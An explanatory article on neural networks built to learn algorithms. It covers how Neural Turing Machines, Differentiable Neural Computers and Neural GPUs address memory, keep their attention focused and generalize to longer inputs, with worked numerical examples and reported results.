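# Neural Turing Machines and Neural GPUs: neural networks built to learn algorithms

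## What does it mean for a neural network to learn an algorithm?

Neural Turing Machines and Neural GPUs are artificial neural networks developed at Google to learn algorithms from examples. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network a separate memory that it reads and writes as it runs. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, put the whole input on a grid of numbers and repeatedly applied one local update rule to that grid. Neural GPUs are named after graphics processors, which carry out many small operations at once. Both teams hoped that training on short inputs would produce a procedure that also works on long ones.

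A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Nobody expects a network to name the object in every photograph correctly, but the standard for long addition is stricter because the schoolbook method gives the right answer for any two numbers, however long.

Binary addition was one of Kaiser and Sutskever's main tasks. The network receives two numbers, lowest bit first, with a plus sign between them, so 5 + 14 becomes 1010+0111 and the correct output is 11001, which is 19. The network is not given the rule for carrying, only problems and their answers, about 10,000 for each length up to 20 bits, or some 200,000 in all. There are about a trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, so a network that adds new 20-bit pairs correctly has not simply stored a table of sums. It may still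 have learned something that works only up to 20 bits. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) point out in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* that, for any finite set of examples, countless programs reproduce the examples but fail on new inputs.

How much a machine must store to add two binary numbers depends on the layout of the input. If the numbers are presented side by side, one bit of each at a time, the machine needs to store only whether it is carrying a 1. Kaiser and Sutskever note that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can do this, and that a variant of an algorithm by Dana Angluin, which involves no neural network, can find the automaton. They chose the harder layout, with one number after the other. Matching bits of two *d*-bit numbers are then *d* + 1 places apart, so a machine that reads from left to right has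 to store the whole first number, and no fixed number of internal states is enough for every *d*.

### Scoring a learned procedure

Length generalization means producing correct output on inputs longer than any in the training data. Graves and colleagues treat it as the mark of a network that has learned a compact internal program. They wanted to know whether a network trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items could copy 100 with no further training. The term covers an increase from 20 bits to 25 as well as one from 20 to 2,000, and no experiment can test every length.

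The choice of score matters too. Exact match is the share of test cases in which every output symbol is correct, and it is the score that Kaiser and Sutskever report. The obvious alternative, the share of individual bits that are correct, can make a poor adder or multiplier look excellent. Suppose a network multiplies 200-bit numbers, so that the product has up to 400 bits, and gets 99.9% of the bits right. If errors fall independently, the chance that a whole product is right is

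$$0.999^{400} \approx 0.67,$$

so one answer in three is wrong. At 4,000 output bits the same accuracy per bit leaves fewer than 2% of the products correct.

Errors in arithmetic usually aren't independent, though. A dropped carry can spoil a whole run of bits, and when the same number of wrong bits is clustered in fewer answers, more answers are entirely correct. Without assuming independence, a network that gets 99.9% of bits right on 400-bit outputs could have an exact-match rate anywhere from 60% (if every wrong answer has a single wrong bit) to 99.9% (if one answer in a thousand is wrong in every bit). Accuracy per bit is therefore a rather poor measure of how often the procedure works. Graves and colleagues used yet another measure, a training loss in bits per sequence, which adds up a penalty for each bit that is larger when the network assigns less probability to the correct value,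 so their figures can't be compared directly with Kaiser and Sutskever's.

### Why every operation has to be differentiable

Both designs get their weights by gradient descent. The method starts from random weights, runs the network on some examples, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

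$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule of calculus backward through the network, from the loss to each weight.

The chain rule requires a useful derivative at every link, and ordinary programs don't have them. For example, some weights might determine the 7 in the instruction "read memory location 7". If one of those weights changes by a millionth, the program still reads location 7 and the loss stays the same. If the weight changes enough, the program reads location 8 instead. The derivative is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where the location changes, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the weights. Lipton and colleagues similarly note that C can express any program, but there is no general way to calculate the gradient of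 a C program and no simple, efficient way to search the space of such programs. To learn an algorithm by gradient descent, a network needs smooth substitutes for reading, writing and branching.

Even then, gradient descent may not find the best set of weights, because the loss has many local minima and flat regions where it can get stuck.

### Recurrent networks and gates

A network with a fixed number of inputs can't take a sequence of arbitrary length. A recurrent network gets around this by reading one symbol at a time and carrying a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version the state $h_t$ after step $t$ is

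$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. This formula is the state transition, the learned rule that turns one state into the next. The same weights serve at every step, so the network will accept an input of any length. Whether it does anything sensible with a long one is a separate matter.

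Training such a network means treating its steps as the layers of one deep network with shared weights. Backpropagation then has to pass through every step. Lipton and colleagues show the problem this causes using a toy network with a single state number and a single recurrent weight. The influence of an early input on a late output shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps between them. Ignoring the sigmoid, a weight of 0.9 multiplies the influence by about 0.00003 after 100 steps, and a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. With the smaller weight, the gradient carries almost no information about what the network should have done with the early input.

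Gates reduce this problem. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number in the network: at 0 it blocks the value and at 1 it lets all of it through. The best-known gated design is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network of 1997. A simpler one, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, comes from Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. With $s$ for the old state and $x$ for the input, Kaiser and Sutskever write it as

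$$u = \sigma(W'x + U's + B'), \qquad r = \sigma(W''x + U''s + B''),$$

$$s_{\text{new}} = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(Wx + U(r \odot s) + B\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that two vectors multiply element by element, and tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The tanh term is a candidate for the new state. The reset gate $r$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate $u$ controls the mixture of old state and candidate. Where $u$ is near 1, the old number stays almost as it was, and where it is near 0 the candidate replaces it. (Some papers swap the roles of $u$ and $1-u$, which is a common source of confusion.)

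The old state enters the formula by addition, which helps training. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, explain that this creates shortcuts for the gradient to travel back over many steps. They compared GRU, LSTM and plain tanh networks of matched size. The three performed similarly on four music datasets, but the gated networks were far better on raw speech. On one speech dataset, the test loss was 7.62 for tanh, 1.26 for LSTM and 0.88 for GRU. Chung and colleagues called the experiments preliminary and drew no conclusion about which gated unit is better.

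A gated memory is still inexact because a standard sigmoid comes close to 1 but never reaches it. If an update gate is at 0.999 and the candidate contributes nothing, a stored number keeps 98% of its value over 20 steps but only 14% over 2,000. A network can therefore pass every test at the training lengths even though its memory decays too fast for long inputs.

### Soft attention

A plain recurrent network has a second weakness, the fixed size of its state. The early neural translation systems read a sentence into one vector and then produced the translation from that vector. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that their quality fell rapidly as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck,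 and kept one vector $h_j$ for each input word instead. Before each output word, a small network gives every position $j$ a score $e_j$. The scores become weights that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of all the vectors:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j.$$

This method, called soft attention, replaces "read location 7" with "read mostly location 7 and a little of everything else". The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through. In translation, a system with attention trained on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), while the single-vector system scored 17.8 despite training on sentences of up to 50 words. This is decent evidence that the single vector was a bottleneck, but BLEU gives credit for partly correct translations, while an answer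 in arithmetic has to be exactly right.

The alternative, hard attention, picks one location at random with probabilities $\alpha_j$. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used both kinds to caption images. They trained the soft version with ordinary backpropagation. For the hard version, they had to estimate the gradient from random samples using REINFORCE, which raises the probability of choices that led to good outputs. These estimates are noisy, and the team needed several extra techniques to reduce the noise.

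A drawback of soft attention is that every read accesses every memory location. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) proposes a tree-structured memory with hard choices. According to the paper, the fully differentiable variant gives exact gradients, but each step takes time proportional to the memory's size.

Blur also grows with length. Suppose the right location scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. It gets 89% of the weight among 20 locations but only 7% among 2,000. If the number of locations grows with the input, a margin that was ample in training can be far too small for longer inputs.

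### Two models of computation

Graves and colleagues based their design on the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell at a time. At each step, a finite table of rules uses the symbol under the head and the machine's current state to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The table stays the same however long the tape is, and a table exists for every algorithm that a computer can run. In a Neural Turing Machine, a neural network called the controller replaces the table, and a finite matrix of numbers replaces the tape. The controller reads from and writes to the matrix using soft attention.

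The Neural GPU resembles a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells with no head. All the cells update at once by the same rule, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its near neighbors. In Rule 110, one such automaton, each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. The rule fits in eight lines (111 gives 0, 110 gives 1, and so on), yet with a suitable starting pattern Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Information moves at most one cell per step, so longer inputs generally need more steps. In a Neural GPU, the cells hold vectors of real numbers, and training determines the rule.

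### Inductive bias

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already shown in the 1990s that a recurrent network of finite size can simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any other. Graves and colleagues accept this result with the condition "*if* properly wired", and training has to find that wiring. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples. The network's structure and the training method make some of these solutions more likely than others, and this built-in tendency is called the inductive bias.

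The copy task shows why a network with a single state vector tends to learn a solution that fails on longer sequences. The training sequences have at most 20 items of eight bits each, or 160 bits in total. A state of a few hundred numbers has room to store each item in a separate slot. Weights that assign a slot to each of the 20 positions would fit every training example, but they would not specify where to store a 21st item. The LSTM that Graves and colleagues trained was almost perfect up to length 20 and got rapidly worse beyond it. This solution would produce that pattern, though other faults could too.

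An external memory makes it easy for a network to express a different solution, which is to write an item at the head's current location, move the head by one, and repeat. The number of weights does not depend on the number of memory locations, so the same weights can be used with a larger memory. The Neural GPU similarly applies the same local rule in every cell of a grid that grows with the input. Either network could still learn a procedure that fails beyond some input length.

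Other designs from 2014 to 2016 had different built-in parts for the same purpose. Some networks used differentiable stacks and queues. Neural random-access machines combined ready-made operations on memory addresses. Neural programmer-interpreters learned from execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a correct run, instead of from answers alone.

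## How does a Neural Turing Machine store and find data?

The memory of a Neural Turing Machine is a matrix of $N$ rows, called memory locations, with $M$ numbers in each. Graves and colleagues used 128 locations of 20 numbers for their copying experiment. At each time step, the controller receives only the current input and what the heads read from memory at the previous step. Its outputs determine where the heads go next and what they write. With one read head, one write head and three possible moves, the controller uses 92 numbers per step to control the heads, while the memory holds 2,560.

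### One time step

A controller's raw outputs can be any real numbers, but the heads need numbers in particular ranges. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, rebuilt the 2014 design in a more stable form and list the function that produces each range:

| Output | Range | Function | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| key $k$ | −1 to 1 | tanh | pattern to search for |
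| key strength $\beta$ | above 0 | softplus | how far the best match dominates |
| interpolation gate $g$ | 0 to 1 | sigmoid | new search or previous position |
| shift weighting $s$ | three numbers summing to 1 | softmax | move back, stay or move forward |
| sharpening exponent $\gamma$ | above 1 | 1 + softplus | removal of blur |
| erase vector $e$ (write heads) | 0 to 1 | sigmoid | which old values to clear |
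| add vector $a$ (write heads) | −1 to 1 | tanh | new values to store |

Softplus is $\log(1+e^x)$, which is always positive. Softmax is the formula that turned scores into weights in soft attention.

From the key, key strength, gate, shift weighting and exponent, each head computes its weighting $w_t$, which has one number for each location. Reading is then a weighted sum of the rows:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

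If all the weight is on one location, the head returns that row exactly. Otherwise it returns a weighted average of the rows. For example, a head with 80% of its weight on a location that holds 0, and 10% on each of two neighbors that hold 1, reads 0.2.

Writing takes two operations, an erase and then an add:

$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot \big[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\big], \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

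Without the erase step, new values would be added to the old ones instead of replacing them. The erase sets a number to zero only if the weighting at that location and the matching entry of the erase vector are both 1. Since $e_t$ and $a_t$ have a separate entry for each column, a head can replace part of a row and leave the rest unchanged. With several write heads, all the erasures happen before any of the additions.

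A write also leaks slightly into every location with a weight above zero. If a neighboring cell has a weight of 0.002 and the erase vector is all ones, the cell loses 0.2% of its contents. After fifty such writes, it would have lost about 10%.

In Faria and Candido Junior's version, the heads write before they read, so a read head can retrieve data written in the same step. The network's output combines the controller's state with the vector read from memory, and that vector also goes back into the controller at the next step.

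### Building a weighting

Each head builds its weighting in four stages. It begins by comparing its key with every row of memory:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)]\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)]\big)}, \qquad K[u,v] = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

$K$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so rows containing (0.1, 0) and (1, 0) match the key (1, 0) equally well.

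For example, suppose five cells hold (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the key is (1, 0). Cell 3 is a perfect match, and cell 2 has a similarity of 0.71. With a key strength of 5, cell 3 gets 80% of the weight and cell 2 gets 19%. With a key strength of 20, cell 3 gets 99.7%.

As with any soft attention, focusing on one location in a larger memory requires a larger gap between its score and the others. If every other location has a similarity of 0, $\beta$ must be about 9.4 to put 99% of the weight on a perfect match among 128 locations, and about 11.7 among 1,280. The controller does not receive the number of locations as an input.

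The interpolation gate then mixes the result of this search with the head's previous weighting:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1-g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

A gate of 1 uses only the search result, and a gate of 0 keeps the head where it was. A gate of 0.5 splits the head equally between the two positions, which is rarely useful.

Next comes a shift, a circular convolution of the gated weighting with the shift weighting:

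$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

The formula moves a copy of the weighting by each allowed shift, scales each copy by that shift's weight and adds the copies. Indices run modulo $N$, so one step forward from the last location leads to the first. Graves and colleagues also tried having the controller output a single number instead of a weight for each shift. An output of 6.7 would give a weight of 0.3 to a shift of 6 and 0.7 to a shift of 7.

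Finally the head raises every weight to the power $\gamma_t$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one again:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

Graves and colleagues describe three ways these stages can work together. With the gate at 1 and no shift, the head goes to the location that best matches the key. With the gate at 1 and a shift, it goes to a location next to the match, so it can find a block of data by its first row and then read the next row. With the gate at 0, it moves from its previous position by the same amount at each step, regardless of the memory's contents. The copying procedure that Graves and colleagues inferred from plots of memory use needs both a search by content to return to the start of the sequence and shifts to move through it.

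Some procedures need to find data by its location, whatever its value. A program that multiplies $x$ by $y$, for example, has to fetch the two numbers from wherever they are stored. In principle, search by content could do this too, because a row could store its own address along with its data. But Graves and colleagues found that built-in shifts were essential for some forms of generalization. A faster variant by Faria and Candido Junior keeps the shifts and drops search by content.

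### Blur and sharpening on five cells

Take a head with all its weight on cell 3 of five, and suppose that it should stay there. The shift weighting comes from a softmax, so it can't put exactly 100% on staying. Graves and colleagues give the example of weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for moving back, staying and moving forward. Applied to the five cells, this gives:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
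|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One shift | 0 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0 |
| One shift, then $\gamma = 3$ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 10 shifts, no sharpening | 0.128 | 0.224 | 0.295 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| 50 shifts, no sharpening | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Sharpening works because powers magnify ratios. The middle cell has 8 times the weight of its neighbor after one shift, and cubing turns that into 512 times:

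$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 2 \times 0.1^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.514} \approx 0.996$$

If the head sharpens with an exponent of 3 at every step, the weight on cell 3 settles at 99.6%. Without sharpening, the weighting is almost uniform after 50 steps, so a read returns the average of all five cells wherever the head started.

In a memory of 128 cells, the blur has more room to spread, and after 50 steps the starting cell still has about 13% of the weight, more than any other. A single large exponent at the end could in theory restore the focus, but it would have to be around 100. Raising such small weights to that power can make them round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, which leads to division by zero. Sharpening a little at each step is therefore much safer.

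Keeping the weighting focused is harder when copying than when staying in place, because the head has to advance one cell per item. Suppose the head puts 90% of its shift weight on moving forward one cell and 10% on staying. Without sharpening, the weighting spreads and falls behind. If it starts at cell 0, then after 50 steps its center is at cell 45, and the correct cell, 50, has only 0.5% of the weight. With a sharpening exponent of 3, a sharply focused head moves about 99.9% of its weight to the next cell at each step, and the lag disappears. Graves and colleagues say only that the weightings would "probably" lose precision without sharpening, but this arithmetic suggests the loss is close to unavoidable unless the shifts are extremely sharp.

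However, sharpening only helps if one weight is larger than the other. A shift of 6.7 followed by an exponent of 3 puts 93% of the weight on the seventh cell along, but a shift of 6.5 splits the weight equally between two cells, and it stays equal whatever the exponent.

### Feedforward and recurrent controllers

The controller can be a feedforward network, which computes its outputs only from the current input and the last read vectors, or a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which also has its own internal state. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a processor, the matrix to a computer's main memory, and the LSTM's state to the processor's registers.

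A feedforward controller has to keep everything it needs for later in the matrix. It can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing the same location at every step. With one read head, it can transform only one stored vector per step, so it needs two read heads to compare or add two stored vectors. An LSTM controller can do this with one head by reading one vector, holding it in its state and reading the other at the next step. This may be why the feedforward version needed eight read and write heads for its best results on sorting. The feedforward version is easier to follow, however, because a plot of its reads and writes shows most of what the network has stored.

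### The cost of soft access, and the end of the tape

Because its attention is soft, a Neural Turing Machine computes a similarity for every row at every step, adds every row into the read vector (nearly all with tiny weights) and updates every row when it writes. Training needs extra memory because plain backpropagation keeps a copy of the matrix from each step. With a million rows of 20 numbers, at 4 bytes per number, the copies from a 100-step run would take up about 8 gigabytes.

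Every location gets a gradient, but the gradient becomes weak once the focus is almost entirely on one location. The derivative of a softmax weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 50% and only 0.004 at 99.6%.

*New Directions For Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2017) describes a method that reduces computation by restricting each read and write to about eight locations, found with a nearest-neighbor search. This is closer to what a computer does, and the restriction loses little because sharply focused heads make little use of most of the memory anyway.

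The matrix also differs from a Turing machine's tape in that it is finite, however large it is. In the copying experiment, Graves and colleagues say that the 128 locations limited how long a sequence the network could copy. Suppose a head writes one item per location, starting at location 0. Item 128 goes into location 127, the next shift wraps around to location 0, and item 129 overwrites item 1. When the head returns to the start to read, it outputs item 129 instead of item 1. The network is still running the correct loop, but nothing in the design records that the memory is full.

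### The Differentiable Neural Computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduces a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), and lists three defects in the Neural Turing Machine. Nothing prevents blocks of stored data from overlapping. The network can't mark used locations as free, so it can't reuse memory during a long input. It can also recover the order of its writes only while it writes to consecutive locations. If the write head jumps elsewhere, the connection between the items written before and after the jump is lost.

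The DNC keeps search by content and replaces the shifts with two new mechanisms. One of them is a usage number between 0 and 1 for each location. Writing to a location raises its usage, and each read head has a free gate $f$ that can lower the usage of whatever the head has just read:

$$\psi_t = \prod_{i} \big(1 - f^i_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}\big), \qquad u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1} \odot w^w_{t-1}\big) \odot \psi_t$$

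Here $w^{r,i}$ is the weighting of read head $i$ and $w^w$ that of the write head. The vector $\psi$ is near 0 for a location that a head has just read with its free gate open, and near 1 for the rest. The network then sorts the locations from least to most used. If $\phi[1]$ is the least used, $\phi[2]$ the next and so on, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t\big[\phi[j]\big] = \big(1 - u_t[\phi[j]]\big) \prod_{i<j} u_t\big[\phi[i]\big].$$

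If five locations have usages of 1, 0.2, 0.1, 1 and 1, location 3 gets a weight of 0.9, location 2 gets 0.08 and the others get 0. If every usage is 1, all the allocation weights are 0, and the network has to free a location before it can allocate one. An allocation gate mixes this weighting with one from a search by content, and a write gate can turn writing off. The sorting isn't quite differentiable, because the result jumps when two locations change places in the order. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they computed gradients and found no harm.

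The other mechanism is an $N \times N$ matrix $L$ that records the order of writing. $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to location $i$ directly after location $j$. A second vector, $p$, tracks which location came last:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t[i]\Big)\, p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

$$L_t[i,j] = \big(1 - w^w_t[i] - w^w_t[j]\big)\, L_{t-1}[i,j] + w^w_t[i]\, p_{t-1}[j]$$

The diagonal of $L$ stays at zero. Each write weakens the old links to and from its location and adds a link from the location written just before it. If the network writes to cell 3, then cell 1, then cell 5, multiplying a read head's weights by $L$ moves the head from cell 3 to cell 1, and multiplying again moves it to cell 5. Multiplying by the transpose of $L$ moves it backward. At each step, three weights, which sum to one, determine how much a read head follows the links forward, follows them backward or searches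 by content.

Both mechanisms worked in small tests. In one, the network had to store and reproduce ten sequences, 50 vectors in all, with only ten memory locations. The plots show it freeing each location after reading it and writing to it again later. In another, Graves and colleagues trained a network with 256 locations and found that it could handle larger inputs when given more locations without retraining, apparently by using one for each fact. A drawback is that $L$ has $N^2$ entries, or 262,144 for the largest memories in the paper, which had 512 locations. Keeping only the few strongest links per location makes the storage proportional to $N$, and did so without visibly hurting performance on a copying task.

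### What the DNC achieved

Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, say they wanted machines that could learn to build and navigate data structures on their own, and most of the experiments involve graphs. The team trained the networks on random graphs. Each input vector encoded a starting node, a link and a destination, and the questions came after the whole graph. The team then tested the networks, without further training, on a map of part of the London Underground and on an invented family tree.

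| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Following seven given links on the Underground map | 98.8% |
| Finding a shortest path of four links on the same map | 55.3% |
| Naming a relative four links away in the family tree | 81.8% |

The best LSTM found averaged 37% on the first and easiest level of the link-following curriculum and never got past it, so the external memory clearly matters. It is more doubtful that the DNC learned an algorithm. A correct path-finding procedure would score 100%, but the DNC misses nearly half of the shortest paths on a map with 84 links, even though the test setup ruled out moves along nonexistent links. Its 98.8% on link-following is much better, but if errors on each link are independent, the same network would get only about 89% of 70-link routes right.

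The team also trained the DNC on a puzzle with up to six blocks on a three-by-three board. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network gets a score for its actions and never sees a correct answer. The DNC read up to ten sets of instructions and then had to carry out one of them. Graves and colleagues trained the DNC and an LSTM 20 times each, and only the DNC completed the curriculum.

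The other main test was bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of computer-generated questions about very short stories. A single DNC trained on all 20 kinds got 3.8% of the answers wrong and failed two kinds, where failure means more than 5% errors. The best earlier system trained this way had 7.5% errors and six failures. However, the 3.8% comes from the best of 20 training runs, which the team picked by its score on separate validation questions. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) lists the DNC's average error over 20 runs as 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

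### Faults in the DNC's addressing

Csordás and Schmidhuber examined the DNC's weightings as it ran and found three faults, the most serious in the search by content. A search usually starts from part of a row, such as a tag, and should return the rest. But cosine similarity compares the key with the whole row, including the part to be retrieved. Suppose each row has 16 numbers, one for a tag and 15 for data. The tag is 1 in the marked row and 0 in the others, and each data number is 1 or −1. A key with a 1 for the tag and zeros elsewhere has a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with the marked row. With a key strength of 5 and 16 rows, the marked row gets 19% of the weight.

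Their remedy is a mask $m$, another vector that the controller outputs, which multiplies the key and every row before the comparison. If the mask removed the data columns completely, the marked row in the example would have a similarity of 1 and get 91% of the weight. In practice, Csordás and Schmidhuber kept every entry of the mask above 0.1, because training was slower when the mask could reach zero. The controller can change the mask at each step. In one task, the network had to produce the second half of a word given the first, and later the first half given the second, and the mask changed when the direction did.

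The second fault is in the freeing of memory. Lowering a location's usage doesn't erase its contents, so a search by content still finds them. A network that tags the start of each sequence will later find the old tag as well as the new one, with the same score. The correction is to multiply the memory itself by $\psi$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \odot \psi_t \mathbf{1}^\top \odot \big(E - w^w_t e_t^\top\big) + w^w_t v_t^\top$$

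$E$ is a matrix of ones and $v$ is the vector to write. Shrinking a row lowers its similarity score only because programs add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator of the cosine similarity to avoid dividing by zero. Without $\epsilon$, the similarity would ignore the row's length. Once a row is short enough, $\epsilon$ outweighs its length and the score falls toward zero. The free gate therefore has to open almost completely, which Csordás and Schmidhuber say it tends to do.

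The links also blur, as the shifts did in the older machine. No write is perfectly focused, so each one adds some noise to $L$, and following a chain of links means multiplying by this noisy matrix repeatedly. The 2016 design had dropped the sharpening stage along with the shifts. Csordás and Schmidhuber restored it by raising the forward and backward weightings to a power set by the controller and then normalizing them. Before the change, their network hardly used the links and searched by content instead. Afterward, it followed the links in every block of a copying task.

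That task was demanding, with up to 14 sequences of up to eight items and only 16 memory locations. The original DNC failed it, while a version with wiping and sharpening solved it without error. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the original solves shorter versions by learning a different tag for each sequence, which would stop working as the number of sequences grows. They admit that this is hard to prove.

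Masking and wiping together reduced the mean error on bAbI to 9.5%, from 16.9% in their own runs of the original. Adding sharpening raised the mean to 11.0% and slowed learning on an associative recall task. They suggest that sharper links help little on bAbI because its questions seldom require reading words in the order they were written. None of the corrections helped with questions that ask for an animal's color given the colors of others of its species, and every version got more than half of those wrong.

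## How does a Neural GPU compute, and how much can it compute?

A Neural GPU has only its grid of cells, which Kaiser and Sutskever call the mental image, in place of a Neural Turing Machine's controller, heads and memory.

### From input to answer

For an input of $n$ symbols, the mental image is $w$ cells wide and $n$ cells long, and each cell holds a vector of $m$ numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever used $w = 4$ and $m = 24$, so there are 96 numbers for each input symbol. They call the 24 numbers in a cell its maps.

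Binary addition needs four symbols: 0, 1, the plus sign and a blank for padding. The network learns a vector for each symbol, called its embedding, and writes the embedding of the $k$-th symbol into the $k$-th cell of the first column. The other three columns start at zero and serve as working space. Every 1 in the input starts as the same 24-number vector, so a cell's initial contents don't show which of the two numbers being added its bit belongs to.

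The update rule is the gated recurrent unit with two changes. No new input arrives after the start, so the input terms disappear, and convolutions replace the matrix multiplications:

$$u = \sigma(U' * s + B'), \qquad r = \sigma(U'' * s + B''),$$

$$\text{CGRU}(s) = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(U * (r \odot s) + B\big).$$

CGRU stands for convolutional gated recurrent unit. The star is the convolution, which for a kernel of three by three cells is

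$$(U * s)[x,y,i] = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{q=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{c=1}^{m} s[x+p,\,y+q,\,c]\; U[p,q,c,i].$$

$U$ contains one 24 by 24 matrix for the cell itself and one for each of its eight neighbors. The network multiplies each of the nine cells' vectors by the corresponding matrix and adds the results. It treats positions outside the grid as zeros and uses the same matrices for every cell.

The original network has two of these layers, each with its own weights, and applies the pair $n$ times:

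$$s_{t+1} = \text{CGRU}_2(\text{CGRU}_1(s_t)), \qquad s_{\text{fin}} = s_n.$$

It then multiplies each vector in the first column of $s_{\text{fin}}$ by an output matrix to get a score for every symbol, and outputs the symbol with the highest score. The training loss depends only on these final scores, so it places no direct constraint on the steps in between.

A kernel bank, which is one such set of nine matrices, contains $3 \times 3 \times 24 \times 24 = 5{,}184$ weights. Each layer has three banks, one for each of the two gates and one for the candidate, so two layers have 31,104 weights. The biases, embeddings and output matrix add a few hundred more. The total matches the figure of about 30,000 that Kaiser and Sutskever give. The state and the number of steps grow with the input. Two 20-bit numbers and a plus sign take up 41 cells, so the state has 3,936 values and passes through 82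 layers. For two 2,000-bit numbers, the state has 384,096 values and passes through 8,002 layers.

The grid doesn't have to be 4 cells wide. Kaiser and Sutskever point out that a grid one cell wide with four times as many maps can represent everything the wider grid can, and they trained a network of width 1 with 64 maps to multiply 2,000-bit numbers. Extra width enlarges the state with fewer weights than extra maps would need. A single column with 96 maps would hold as many numbers as the original grid, but its kernels would need about 166,000 weights, even if they were only one cell wide.

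With thousands of layers in a row, small losses in each gate would add up. Kaiser and Sutskever therefore stretched the sigmoid slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1:

$$\sigma'(x) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ 1.2\,\sigma(x) - 0.1)\big).$$

This gate is exactly 1 whenever $x$ is above about 2.4, and while it is 1, the number it controls doesn't change. The disadvantage is that the derivative is zero beyond the cutoff, so when an example pushes a gate that far, gradient descent can't use that example to work out how to move the gate back. Kaiser and Sutskever say only that the cutoff "helps slightly".

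### Adding 7 and 1

With the lowest bit first, 7 and 1 are 1110 and 1000 as four-bit numbers. To add them, the Neural GPU starts with 1110+1000 in its first column, and the correct answer is 0001, which is 8. The lowest bits of the two numbers are in cells 1 and 6, the next two are in cells 2 and 7, and so on, so matching bits are always five cells apart.

To add a pair, the network has to bring information about both bits to the same cell. A three-by-three kernel can copy a number from a cell to its neighbor in one layer. The reset gate provides a slightly faster route, because the candidate for a cell uses its neighbor's reset gate, which depends on the neighbor's own neighbors. Information can therefore travel up to two cells per layer, or four cells per step.

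Because of this speed limit, the number of steps has to grow with the length of the input. When the network adds two 2,000-bit numbers, a carry can run the whole way, so the lowest bit of the first number can affect bit 2,001 of the answer. Those two cells are 2,000 places apart, so the network needs at least 500 steps, and it has 4,001.

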